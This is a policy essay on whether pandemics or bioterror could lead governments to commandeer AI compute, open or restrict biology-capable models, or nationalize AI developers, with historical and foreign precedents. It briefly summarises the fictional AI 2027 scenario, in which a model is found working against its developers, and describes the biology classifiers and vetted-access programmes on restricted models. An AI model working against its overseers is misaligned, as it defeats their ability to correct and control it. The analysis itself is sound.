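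Design took very little of the time needed to develop a COVID-19 vaccine in 2020. Moderna settled on the genetic sequence for its vaccine on 13 January, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and regulators authorized the vaccine on 18 December. An AI that designed it instantly would have saved two days out of eleven months. This was a favourable case because researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years. With a less familiar virus, finding a working design could take much longer, and AI might save months.

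The later steps are harder to shorten. AI can help analyse trial data, but a trial still has to wait until enough participants have caught the disease and side effects have had time to appear, which is why the FDA had its two-month rule. Factories also need equipment, ingredients and trained staff, so more computing power would not have sped up production when vaccine makers fell behind in early 2021.

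### How much computing power would this take?

To train a frontier model, a company links tens of thousands of chips or more and runs them on one job for weeks or months. Running a copy of the finished model takes far fewer chips, and copies can run separately, even in different data centres.

Running a model is cheap for one scientist. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post, describes a test that asked several models to explain a chemical method for removing human DNA from patient samples, which makes a pathogen's DNA easier to find. Full answers took 3 to 27 minutes and cost $0.05 to $2.15. If 10,000 scientists each asked 50 such questions a day at $2 per question, they would spend $1 million a day. Over 60 days they would spend $60 million, about an eighth of the price of General Motors' ventilators.

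Training a specialised biological model takes more computing power, but still little by the AI industry's standards. A thousand H100 chips running at a third of their rated speed would reach 10^23 operations, the reporting threshold for such models in President Biden's 2023 order, in about three and a half days. They would need almost ten years to reach the order's general threshold of 10^26, which the largest training runs have since passed. Some biological models have used more than 10^24 operations in training, which would take the same chips a month or two.

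Scientists have mostly run epidemic forecasts and drug simulations on public machines. *Developing Distributed High-performance Computing Capabilities of an Open Science Platform* (2023), for example, describes software for epidemic analysis whose developers used clusters at the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory. Screening huge numbers of molecules as possible drugs takes the most computing power, and in 2020 scientists used some of the world's largest supercomputers to do it.

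### The supercomputers of 2020

The COVID-19 High Performance Computing (HPC) Consortium is the only direct precedent for a government gathering computing power to fight a disease, and it was voluntary. IBM proposed it to the White House on 17 March 2020, President Trump was due to present it at a news conference on 22 March, and the first research project started on 26 March. Brase, Campbell and colleagues (2022) report in *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* that the founders signed no formal legal agreement. Members declared that they would provide computers and expertise free of charge, at their own risk.

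The Consortium's founding members included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, NASA and several national laboratories. Within months it had grown to 43 members and doubled its capacity to more than 600 petaflops, or 600 million billion operations per second. It had about 50,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that AI companies also use. Reviewers considered more than 200 proposals and supported over 115 projects. Users included scientists in 17 countries (Thomas, 2021, *COVID-19 HPC Consortium reflects on past year*).

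That capacity is small by current standards. Supercomputer centres usually quote their speed in high-precision arithmetic, and an H100 performs about 34 trillion such operations per second, according to Nvidia's specifications. The whole Consortium was equivalent to roughly 18,000 H100s on that measure, less than 2% of what Colossus 2 in Memphis holds today. Researchers may not have used all of it. The Consortium never set up a shared accounting system, so it has no good record of how much computing time its projects used.

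Some of the projects produced useful leads. A group at the University of Tennessee found three approved drugs that made the live virus less infectious in tests, and two went into clinical trials. Engineers at Duke University simulated the air flow needed to share one ventilator between patients with different lungs and applied to the FDA for emergency use. Another project tested over 300 candidate molecules in the laboratory and found 20 potent against one of the virus's main proteins.

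But the Consortium's organisers, who had every reason to present it well, concede that its direct effect on the pandemic was "mixed". Projects close to patient care did worst. Their researchers had less experience with supercomputers, struggled to get patient data, and had few links to the hospitals and agencies managing the response. More chips would not have solved any of these problems. *Pandemic Informatics* (2020) similarly described computing power as "only one part of the solution" while the Consortium was still running.

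Because the Consortium had no formal agreements, members could support only work that scientists would publish openly, so drug companies could not use the machines for confidential research. Brase and colleagues think this probably reduced the Consortium's impact. A government contract, with or without a priority rating, could have set terms for confidential work.

### Three ways to order computing power

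The mildest option is a rated order for cloud hours. A health agency would specify the type and number of chips, the dates and the software. The cloud company could usually choose whose work to postpone, and might start with customers who pay less because they accept interruptions. An AI developer renting from the same company might not notice any change.

Allocating a whole cluster is much more disruptive than placing an order for rented chips, and its legal basis is weaker. Officials would pick a data centre and decide who could use it, and the owner or tenant would have to save its work and leave. This would make sense only for a job that needed thousands of closely linked chips at once, such as training a large model. Most drug screening does not need this, because each molecule requires a separate calculation that can run anywhere.

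Priority use of a finished model would probably help most scientists more than either. The developer would keep running the model on its own chips and process approved laboratories' requests first, so officials would not have to move any software or find engineers to manage a cluster. If the extra requests filled the available capacity, the developer could slow service to other customers without pausing training of its next model.

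Officials also could not treat all chips as interchangeable. In 2020, scientists wanted to use AutoDock-GPU, a program that predicts how well a molecule fits a viral protein, on Summit, then one of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Summit had more than 27,000 GPUs, but the program relied on a software standard that Summit did not support. The scientists first had to write a new version, as *GPU-Accelerated Drug Discovery with Docking on the Summit Supercomputer* (2020) describes.

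A cluster's usefulness also depends on the precision a task needs. AI developers train models with low-precision arithmetic because it is faster, while many scientific simulations need high precision. *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* lists the speed of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, as 537 petaflops at high precision and four times that at the precision typical of AI training. On many AI chips the gap is far wider. A cluster with a very high advertised speed could therefore be much slower than expected for a team simulating molecules, although it would suit anyone who wanted to run an AI model. The Consortium had a committee just to match projects to machines, and a government that seized a cluster would need something similar.

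### How long would an order delay a training run?

Suppose a developer is 90 days from finishing a training run on one cluster, and the government takes 20% of the chips for the next 60 days. The run continues at 80% of its normal speed, so the developer completes 48 days' worth of work in that time and has 42 left. The run finishes on day 102, 12 days late. If the government takes the whole cluster, the run stops for 60 days and finishes on day 150. The delay equals the share of chips taken multiplied by the time the government keeps them, provided it returns them before the run ends.

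This calculation assumes that training speed is proportional to the number of chips, that the developer can pause and resume without losing work, that it cannot find replacement chips, and that the government returns the chips on time and in working order.

The first assumption is the most doubtful. Engineers divide a training run among chips in a fixed pattern, and they may not be able to remove 20% of the chips without reorganising the rest. The removed chips may also be the ones that connect the others. The table includes a case in which the developer can use only half the cluster after losing 20%.

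| Order lasting 60 days | Work done by day 60 | Run finishes | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% taken, the rest works normally | 48 days' worth | Day 102 | 12 days |
| 20% taken, and the developer replaces half of it | 54 days' worth | Day 96 | 6 days |
| 20% taken, but only half the cluster remains usable | 30 days' worth | Day 120 | 30 days |
| Whole cluster taken | None | Day 150 | 60 days |

If engineers also need three days to clear the cluster for the government and three more to restart the training run afterwards, the delay in the last case grows from 60 days to 66.

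If the cluster held 100,000 H100s, the 20% order would give the government 20,000 of them, slightly more than the entire HPC Consortium by the measure above. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, 60 days would cost about $86 million. This is a modest sum for a federal pandemic programme, so the government would not have to use its compulsory powers because of price alone. Judging by Epoch AI's estimates, 20,000 H100s would probably have been less than 0.2% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

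A 12-day delay would annoy a developer, but a competitor could overtake it if the delay lasted 60 days. Officials could reduce the harm by taking a small share of the chips from each of several cloud companies, as long as the scientists did not need them all in one place.

### Opening a restricted model to scientists

The models most useful in an outbreak may be blocked from helping with it. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the company blocked it from answering almost all biology questions, because tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each request and send those they flag to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that a more precise classifier had cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in testing. But requests about virology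 and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

A company can open such a model to scientists without retraining it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. At first, only a few vetted partners in cyber defence could use Mythos 5. Anthropic has since started a verification programme that gives life scientists looser biological filters, and according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it offers the newest version to vetted organisations for biology as well as cybersecurity. A government could therefore use an emergency order to tell a company whom to admit and how quickly, which would be far simpler than telling it how to change the model.

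A health agency might give the company a list of laboratories working on the outbreak, confirm the identities of their staff, and ask it to lift the filters on the staff's accounts for a limited time. The company could keep recording what those users asked. Most developers would probably agree without an order, as Anthropic did when the CDC ran into refusals in 2025. An order would matter if a company considered a laboratory too risky for unfiltered access or took weeks to vet it.

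The company might have good reason to hesitate. Scientists have to grow a dangerous virus to make some vaccines against it, so legitimate work can look like preparation for an attack. Professional credentials do not rule out misuse. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support biological weapons development. If officials rushed the vetting during an outbreak, they could give the same help to someone who would misuse it. Restricting each laboratory to the tasks it needs would lower the risk, but classifiers already struggle to separate harmless requests from dangerous ones.

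Who counts as a trusted user also matters abroad. OpenAI gave the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) access to GPT-Rosalind. CEPI is an international group that aims to have vaccines ready within 100 days of a new threat, and it was working on an Ebola outbreak at the time. A ban on access by foreign nationals could exclude many of its scientists. Anthropic said the June directive covered even the company's own foreign employees.

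### Withdrawing a model's biological abilities

If investigators suspected that a model had helped someone make a pathogen, the government might want to restrict access instead. Such a restriction can cut off more people than intended. After the June directive, Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no quick way to check nationalities. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let it restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5 did not return until 1 July, so an order about computer security kept people from using it for unrelated work for almost three weeks.

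An order limited to biology would do less damage. A developer could make its classifiers block nearly all biology requests, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5, without affecting the model's other abilities. It could do this quickly if it had kept an earlier, stricter classifier. Doctors and patients would lose answers to some harmless questions, and scientists would lose help during the outbreak unless the order exempted vetted laboratories. With that exemption, the government could open the model's biology abilities to researchers while withdrawing them from the public.

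Such an order would work only if the abilities were hard to find elsewhere. In the blog post's test, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 refused the question about patient samples, while every open-weight model answered it. Two of them, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 85%, compared with 75% for the older Opus 5. A US order could not withdraw the open-weight models because their weights are already public. But this was one question about a routine laboratory method, marked by the scientist who wrote it, so it does not show that open models can match Fable 5 on the tasks that worry governments.

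### Would need alone justify commandeering?

Government laboratories already have much of the computing power that scientists used in 2020. At the start of the pandemic, the Energy Department ran the two most powerful supercomputers in the world. Its laboratories formed a research group, the National Virtual Biotechnology Laboratory, which supported the drug-discovery work described in *Pandemic Drugs at Pandemic Speed* (2021). But the government lacks a frontier model of its own and the staff to build one, and taking a company's chips would provide neither.

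AI companies also offer some help voluntarily. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised the government "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research, without saying how large. It has since offered 10,000 scientists free or discounted subscriptions, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026). OpenAI pays for selected developers of biological defences to use GPT-Rosalind. These offers are good publicity and cost the companies little, so they do not prove that an AI company would interrupt an important training run. The gifts of 2020 are also weak evidence, because they came before the AI boom made large clusters so valuable.

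The case for compulsion is strongest when time is short. Cloud companies often rent out their chips far in advance, and a health agency that suddenly needed 20,000 linked chips might find none available at a reasonable price. A rated order for a few weeks would solve that problem, as would an agreement made before the outbreak. Brase and colleagues support a proposed National Strategic Computing Reserve, modelled partly on the system under which airlines commit planes to the military for emergencies. Companies would promise computing power in advance, agree on payment and practise handing it over. With such a reserve, the government would rarely need to issue an order.

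Taking a whole cluster is much harder to justify on medical grounds, since 20% of one large cluster would exceed everything the Consortium offered. The government could need far more computing power if a pandemic kept so many people from work that it wanted AI to replace them in hospitals, offices and supply networks. Even then, it would want developers to run their finished models for more users, which they would do better than a government agency that had just taken over their machines.

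## Would a biological emergency lead as far as nationalization?

A biological emergency would probably not lead to nationalization, although an attack traced to an AI model would make it much more likely than a natural pandemic would. Some forecasters expect the US government to take charge of advanced AI within a few years, and politicians on the left and right want public stakes in AI companies, but hardly any of them give disease as the reason.

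### Forecasts of a government project

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of advanced AI project by 2027 or 2028. His model was Washington's response to COVID-19. He recalls that almost nobody took the virus seriously in late February 2020, yet within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved trillions of dollars. He expected officials to be just as slow to notice advanced AI, and then to react crudely and on a huge scale.

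Aschenbrenner used COVID-19 only as an analogy in this forecast and did not predict that a pandemic would cause the project. He mentioned an AI that helps novices make biological weapons as one of several demonstrations that might frighten Washington, and thought the discovery of Chinese spies inside AI companies was fairly likely to be a major factor.

He also wrote that the project "doesn't need to look like literal nationalization". He expected something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, perhaps a joint venture in which AI and cloud companies merged their efforts more or less voluntarily. Shareholders could keep their shares under this arrangement. The COVID-19 analogy supports his point about speed but offers little evidence about ownership, because Congress mostly provided money in March 2020.

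*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, comes closer to a seizure. A company called OpenBrain leads the field, and in July 2027 outside testers find that one of its models can guide amateurs through designing a biological weapon. The government does not take over the company, but in August it draws up a plan to use the DPA to take data centres from OpenBrain's American rivals and give them to OpenBrain if China threatens the American lead. The transfer would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%.

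In one of the two endings, the president carries out a version of this plan after researchers find signs that OpenBrain's newest model is working against them. He shuts down the most advanced AI projects of five trailing companies and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, this is possible because the companies' leaders cooperate. They accept token payments instead of suing, and they get places in the merged project, which executives and officials oversee together. Without their cooperation, such an order might not survive in court.

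Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, said in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that he and his co-authors did not predict full nationalization. He expected governments to get involved when AI mastered hacking, so some rules might already exist by the time it could help produce biological weapons. Events in 2026 have followed that order so far, since hacking, not biology, led the White House to start reviewing new models.

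Other calls for a government project have a similar basis. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites a formal recommendation for a "Manhattan Project for AGI" from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The main concern in the paper is Chinese espionage and sabotage.

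### What Washington has taken over before

The US government has taken over whole industries, usually during wars. In December 1917 President Wilson took control of the railways, which could not keep up with wartime traffic. A 1916 law allowed him to do this in wartime. Congress later guaranteed the owners a rent based on their past earnings, and the government returned the railways in March 1920. By the definitions used above for AI companies, this was commandeering, not nationalization, because the owners kept legal ownership.

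The 1918 influenza pandemic killed about 675,000 Americans but did not lead the federal government to take over any industry. The railways were under federal control at the time, but for other reasons. The 1918 case is weak evidence about a modern pandemic, because the federal government did far less about public health then.

Two emergencies in the autumn of 2001 are more useful for comparison. In one, letters containing anthrax killed five people, and the US health secretary threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro. Bayer cut its price from $1.77 to 95 cents a pill, and the government did not override the patent or take over the company. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory. Congress tightened the rules for laboratories that handled dangerous pathogens but did not nationalize private ones.

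The attacks of 11 September led to more direct control. Private companies had been screening airline passengers, but within ten weeks Congress passed a law that gave the job to federal employees at nearly all airports. The government took over the work, without buying the companies, because the screening had to continue and the public no longer trusted private companies to do it. If an AI model helped someone carry out an attack, officials might make the same argument about its developer.

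The government has also acquired stakes in companies by rescuing them. It took about 61% of General Motors in 2009, when the carmaker went bankrupt, and sold its last shares in 2013. In a smaller rescue during the COVID-19 pandemic, the Treasury lent $700 million in July 2020 to YRC Worldwide, a struggling trucking company that carried freight for the military, and received almost 30% of its shares. It also obtained rights to buy shares in airlines that took federal aid. The pandemic therefore led to some public ownership, through the economic rescue rather than the medical response.

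### Calls for public ownership in 2026

The most detailed proposal comes from Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. The bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the largest AI companies. A seven-member commission would vote those shares to block decisions it thought would hurt the public, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Fortune (2026) reported that the bill would cover AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales.

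In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also proposed giving the government equal representation on the companies' boards. With half the votes and half the seats, the government could block almost anything, though it might need other shareholders' support to impose its own plan. This comes very close to nationalization. Sanders cites concerns about jobs, privacy, and mental health, along with the claim that AI companies built their products on everyone's knowledge.

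President Trump has been less specific. In June he told reporters that a public stake would make Americans "a partnership in this revolution". *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) linked the remark to growing distrust of AI among Trump's own supporters. When TIME asked him on 28 September whether he would nationalize the frontier AI companies, he said no, according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). Asked about buying shares in them, he said "I might" and pointed to the money he said the government had made on Intel.

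By November 2026, the government had bought stakes in 40 companies, including Intel, in a little over a year, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026). It paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of Intel, much of it from grants that Intel was already due to receive. Klaassen considers these purchases bids for control, unlike past bailouts. They show that this administration does not need an emergency to become a shareholder, although a 9.9% stake is far short of full ownership.

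Other proposals go further. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), by security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders, argues that the government should take over both companies if investors abandon them, because their models could then serve democratic values instead of profits. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wants the government to use the DPA to seize AI companies without paying their owners. The DPA no longer allows such seizures, and the Constitution requires compensation.

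Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes both "hard" nationalization (outright government ownership) and "soft" versions such as federal shareholdings. He argues that industries discover which ideas work through competition, and that if the government owned part of AI companies, officials would end up deciding which companies and technical methods deserve support. His argument applies more to permanent public ownership than to a temporary order in a pandemic, which could leave most of the industry unaffected.

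### Why a government might stop short

COVID-19 is the simplest reason to doubt that a biological emergency would lead to nationalization. The government bought medical goods and vaccines without taking over any of the companies that made them. But those companies mostly wanted to help, and the public did not blame any of them for the disease. COVID-19 is therefore weaker evidence of how the government would treat a company that refused to help or seemed responsible for the outbreak.

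Cost is another obstacle. Sanders's office estimates that half of the largest AI companies would be worth $7 trillion, roughly what the federal government spends in a year. Renting 20,000 advanced chips for 60 days, by contrast, would cost about $86 million. Sanders's bill avoids the expense of buying shares by collecting a tax in shares, which the companies would surely challenge in court. Companies might offer some shares cheaply, as OpenAI reportedly did, in return for protection or favourable rules, but they would be much less likely to offer a controlling share.

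The government also lacks people who can run a frontier AI company. It could keep the existing managers and staff, as it largely did with the railways, but an AI company depends more on people who could leave. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by a former engineer at a frontier AI company who writes under the name jhallard, argues that much of such a company's value is in its researchers' unwritten knowledge, which officials could not seize. No recipe reliably produces a leading model, so teams make many decisions from experience and instinct. Many senior researchers are already rich, and California does not enforce agreements that would stop them from joining a competitor.

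The essay describes an imaginary dispute in which the government forces Anthropic to retrain its model. The company obeys, but takes twice as long as usual because people stop working late and begin documenting everything to protect themselves. Three or four important researchers leave within a month. Investors become nervous, the company struggles to pay for the computing power it has promised to buy, and the government rescues it in exchange for board seats. By the time the government gains control, competitors have overtaken the company and it is no longer at the frontier.

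This story is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. jhallard cites Meta, which hired top researchers for tens of millions of dollars each and still had not caught up with the leaders when the essay appeared. That example suggests that a new team is hard to assemble, but it is weaker evidence about whether an existing team would fall apart under a new owner. The real dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic did not visibly slow the company, which announced Mythos about five weeks after the government designated it a supply chain risk. But Anthropic was resisting the government, and its researchers might have been less willing to stay if it had given in.

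The argument from staff knowledge also matters less in a short emergency. jhallard expects a model the government obtained by force to fall behind its competitors within a few months. Scientists searching for a drug could still use it during those months. Staff might be more willing to work for the government during a deadly outbreak than in a dispute about weapons.

Automation could weaken the argument further, because a company whose AI systems do most of the research depends less on people who might resign. The essay contrasts a company that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers with one that needs 15 executives, whom a government could pressure or replace much more easily. It calls the result "nationalization by patience", because the government could wait until the staff had lost their bargaining power. The wait might be short, since the employees who asked Washington in July 2026 for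 ways to pace automated AI research warned that such research was close. However, the last few people who understand the systems could become even harder to replace.

The best reason for a government not to nationalize is that it can get most of what it wants without ownership. A rated order can secure priority access to a model, and an export restriction can take a model off the market, as one did in June. Both leave the company responsible for its staff, debts and lawsuits. The usual objection is that partial control depends on the company's honesty, since officials may not know whether it has withdrawn a dangerous model or is still using it internally. Inspectors with access to its data centres could check for less than a takeover would cost, although they would need enough expertise to understand what they saw.

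### When officials want to remove a danger

In a natural pandemic, the government would want help from AI companies, and scientists could get most of what they needed through a contract. A disorderly takeover might interrupt their service. A natural outbreak is more likely to lead to public ownership through an economic rescue. American share prices fell by about a third in five weeks in early 2020, and AI companies that have promised to spend huge sums on computing power could run out of money in a similar crash. The government might then lend to them in exchange for shares. But technology companies recovered quickly in 2020, as people worked and shopped more online, and a future pandemic could increase demand for AI in the same way.

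An engineered pandemic with no sign of AI involvement would add a reason to restrict what models can explain about biology. The restrictions would have to cover every company with a capable model, because an attacker could switch from a restricted model to an unrestricted one. Nationalizing a single developer would leave other companies' models uncovered, and nationalizing all of them would be an extreme step when Congress could impose the same restrictions by law.

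If investigators found that a model had helped the attacker, the government's first aim would be to stop anyone else from using it that way. Most of the arguments against nationalization become weaker at that point:

- The loss of researchers would no longer deter the government, because it would not need them to shut the model down.
- A company that fell behind its competitors might look like an acceptable price, or even a benefit.
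- Voters who would object to the seizure of a successful company might support it after a large number of deaths.

An order to withdraw the model would still be quicker than a takeover, and neither could recall weights that other people had already copied.

Officials would have a stronger reason to own the model if they wanted to restrict access to it but still use it. The model that helped design a pathogen might also be among the best tools for designing a vaccine against it. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear technology after the Second World War. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear materials and the plants that made them under government ownership, while private companies ran many of the plants under contract. A government could likewise take custody of a model's weights and pay the developer's staff to run it for approved scientists.

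Lawsuits could have the same result. Victims' families would sue the developer, and the claims might bankrupt it. Its model weights would then be among the assets for sale, and the government would be very unlikely to let the highest bidder take them. It might instead buy the weights or take over the company.

A slow investigation would make nationalization less likely. The FBI did not publicly name its main suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks until 2008. A developer's chat records could speed up an investigation if the attacker had used its service, but an attacker who ran a downloaded model on private computers might leave no such records. By the time investigators had proof, the public might have lost interest in drastic measures, or Congress might have passed ordinary regulations.

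### A chain of probabilities

Nationalization would require several things to happen in turn, so its overall probability shrinks quickly with each step. The figures below illustrate how the probabilities multiply and are not a forecast. Each probability after the first assumes that the previous steps have happened.

| Step | Natural pandemic | Engineered, no sign of AI | AI model helped |
|---|---|---|---|
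| A severe outbreak of this kind begins before the end of 2029 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Officials decide that AI developers matter to the response | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| They use compulsory powers on a leading developer | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| They go on to take a controlling share of one | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| **Nationalization, once the outbreak has begun** | **0.02** | **0.04** | **0.2** |
| **Nationalization, counted from today** | **0.001** | **0.0004** | **0.001** |

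For a natural pandemic, the estimate is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. The last factor, the chance of going from compulsion to ownership, is probably too high, since none of the 73 rated orders during COVID-19 led to a takeover. If it were 1% instead of 20%, the estimate would fall to one in 20,000.

In these figures, an outbreak that AI helped cause is a tenth as likely as a natural one, but ten times more likely to lead to nationalization if it happens, so the total probability of nationalization is the same for both. The probability of compulsion changes most, rising from 0.2 to 0.8. The government has already ordered a developer to restrict access to its models over a security problem, so a weaker response to a deadly attack would be surprising. The probability of ownership rises only from 0.2 to 0.25, because an order to withdraw a model would already achieve much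 of what ownership would.

A chain like this can also mislead, because each extra step lowers the total, even when the step is nearly certain and the author has underestimated its probability. The table also leaves out other routes, such as an economic rescue in which officials never compel anyone. Its most useful result is the contrast between the columns, which depends more on the reasons for each number than on the exact values.

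### How much would happen anyway?

Adding the three totals gives 0.0024, or 0.24%. This includes cases in which a government would nationalize an AI company during an outbreak but would have done so by the same date without one, because of competition with China, hacking, job losses or a wish to share the profits.

If this is true of half the cases, the outbreaks would add 0.12 percentage points to the chance of nationalization by the end of 2029. If the baseline chance, without any outbreak, is 3%, the total would be 3.12%, and biological emergencies would account for about 4% of it. With a baseline of 1%, they would account for roughly a tenth. These figures are illustrative, like those in the table, but biological emergencies would be the main cause only if the baseline were far lower or an AI-assisted attack far more likely.

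The baseline chance of nationalization is hard to estimate. Trump has ruled it out, but a new president will take office in January 2029. Sanders's bill and the government's 40 shareholdings show that public ownership has support. However, most of those holdings are in other industries, and none of the stakes Trump has discussed would give the government control of an AI developer.

The share of nationalizations that would have happened anyway probably also differs between emergencies. Help with finding drugs is a weak reason to take over a company, so a president who did so in a natural pandemic would probably have wanted to already, and would be using the disease as an opportunity. An attack traced to an AI model could change the minds of officials who had opposed nationalization. Most of the nationalization risk that a biological emergency would add therefore comes from attacks of this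 kind, which are the rarest outbreaks.

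## What could governments outside the United States do?

Many governments can take over private property during an epidemic, and in 2020 several did so more openly than the United States. They could use some of the same laws to take over a data centre. But a government can seize only what is on its own territory, and most of the computing power and weights behind frontier AI are in the United States. In a pandemic, America's allies would probably care more about keeping access to American models than about seizing AI.

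### Seizures and deals in 2020

| Place | What the authorities obtained | Method | Period | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Respirators and surgical masks | Seizure by decree | 3 March to 31 May 2020 | Direct losses, but no profit |
| Spain | Private hospitals and their staff, where public ones could not cope | Compulsory order | From 15 March 2020, at first for three months | No terms in the order |
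| Ireland | Use of 18 private hospitals | Negotiated contract | April to June 2020 | Operating costs, €289.2 million in total |
| Wuhan, China | Dormitories at more than ten colleges | Seizure | Early 2020 | Return or compensation, by law |
| Wuhan, China | Hotel rooms for medical workers | Voluntary offer | Early 2020 | None, though owners later asked for aid |

France requisitioned masks two weeks before President Trump made his first finding under the DPA. Its *Décret no 2020-190 du 3 mars 2020* (2020) took FFP2 respirators, the European counterpart of the N95, from any organization that held them, and surgical masks from manufacturers and distributors. It also claimed all the masks of both kinds that French factories would make until the end of May. Anyone who disobeyed risked six months in prison and a fine of up to €10,000, according to *Covid-19: requisition regime for respiratory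 masks* (2020), by the law firm CMS.

The seizure stopped factories from using their own respirators, even to protect their staff at work, and many workers reportedly planned to walk out. On 20 March the government exempted most newly imported masks so that companies would look for supplies abroad. It could still requisition masks from an importer that brought in more than five million in a quarter, but only if the health minister responded within 72 hours of the import request. One member of parliament complained to the Assemblée nationale that this threshold made the requisition almost useless. A government that seized AI chips would face the same difficulty, because suppliers would have a reason to send the next shipment elsewhere.

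Spain gave itself broader powers. Its state-of-alarm decree, *Real Decreto 463/2020, de 14 de marzo* (2020), let the health minister temporarily occupy factories and any other premises, requisition goods, and compel people to work. The next day, *Orden SND/232/2020, de 15 de marzo* (2020) put private hospitals at the disposal of regional governments whose own hospitals could not cope. The Junta de Castilla y León's *Orden SAN/410/2020* (2020) ended that region's use of private hospitals under the order in May, and the national state of alarm ended on 21 June. Spain's Constitutional Court later struck down parts of the decree, including limits on people's movement, but not the requisition clauses.

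Neither the decree nor the order set out how the state would pay. Busto Lago (2024), in *La responsabilidad del Estado por la puesta a disposición de bienes privados*, argues that Spain's general laws on emergencies and expropriation entitled the hospitals' owners to compensation anyway. Government lawyers replied that owners could claim only if the emergency rules themselves provided for it. Busto Lago also points out that regional health services could have hired the hospitals through emergency contracts, without a requisition.

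In March 2020, Spain's Civil Guard seized a company's medical supplies from a warehouse in Castilla y León. The Supreme Court ruled in the company's favour almost five years later, in February 2025 (Iglesias Sevillano, 2025, *Jurisdicción contencioso-administrativa y responsabilidad patrimonial*). By then, the central government accepted that the company was owed payment but argued that the region should pay because it had used the supplies. The court disagreed and awarded the company the value of the goods plus 5%, with interest from the day after the seizure.

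Ireland avoided such disputes over principle by signing a contract with its private hospitals. The state agreed to cover the hospitals' operating costs, paid 80% of each month's estimate in advance, and had accountants check the final bill, according to the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann Debate* (2020), an Irish parliamentary record. In return, it gained the use of about 8,000 staff and 1,700 inpatient beds, according to the HSE's *PQ 14206 21* (2021), a letter from Ireland's public health service. England's health service made a similar at-cost deal with private hospitals in March 2020.

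The Irish contract was quick, but the government bought too much. The Currency's *A public private arrangement* reported that the government never used more than 45% of the hospitals' capacity and ended up in a dispute over the bill. A second deal, in January 2021, covered up to 30% of capacity at an estimated €47 million a month, about half the monthly cost of the first, according to Business Post's *HSE's latest private hospitals Covid deal estimated to cost €47 million*. A government reserving chips for a disease whose course it could not predict might also buy too much. It could limit the cost by starting with a small share and an option to take more.

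In Wuhan, where the pandemic began, the authorities turned student dormitories into temporary wards. Wang (2020), writing in the state newspaper China Daily, defended the requisition as lawful but reported public anger that workers had thrown students' belongings outside. More than 300 independent hotel owners and landlords belonged to an online group that offered medical workers free rooms, and hundreds of hotels then asked the city for financial aid, according to The China Project's *Hundreds of hotels in Wuhan call for financial aid*. Companies that volunteer help early in a crisis may therefore expect payment if the crisis lasts.

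### European law and AI

The European Union (EU) has no single equivalent of the DPA. Its emergency powers over industry are spread across several laws, and none clearly lets EU officials order a company to provide computing power or access to a model.

Under a 2022 EU regulation on medical countermeasures, national ministers meeting in the EU's Council can activate emergency powers for up to six months at a time during a public health emergency. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can then track supplies of countermeasures, buy them for member states and support extra production. The regulation's definition of countermeasures is broad enough to include services needed to respond to a disease, so the Commission could probably use it to buy AI access for researchers, though it could not force a developer to sell.

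The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, looks more like the DPA. In an emergency, the Commission can ask companies to prioritize orders for certain scarce goods, but the request binds a company only once it accepts. The law also largely leaves medical supplies and semiconductors to other legislation.

Under the EU's Chips Act of 2023, once the Council has declared a chip supply crisis, the Commission can require some manufacturers in Europe to fill priority-rated orders for critical sectors, including health. The power applies mainly to factories that received special status or public support under EU policy. It would do little for a health agency that needed AI quickly, because Europe's factories do not make the most advanced AI chips, most of which come from Taiwan, and a new order would take months to fill. It would be more useful for obtaining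 the ordinary chips used in ventilators and laboratory equipment.

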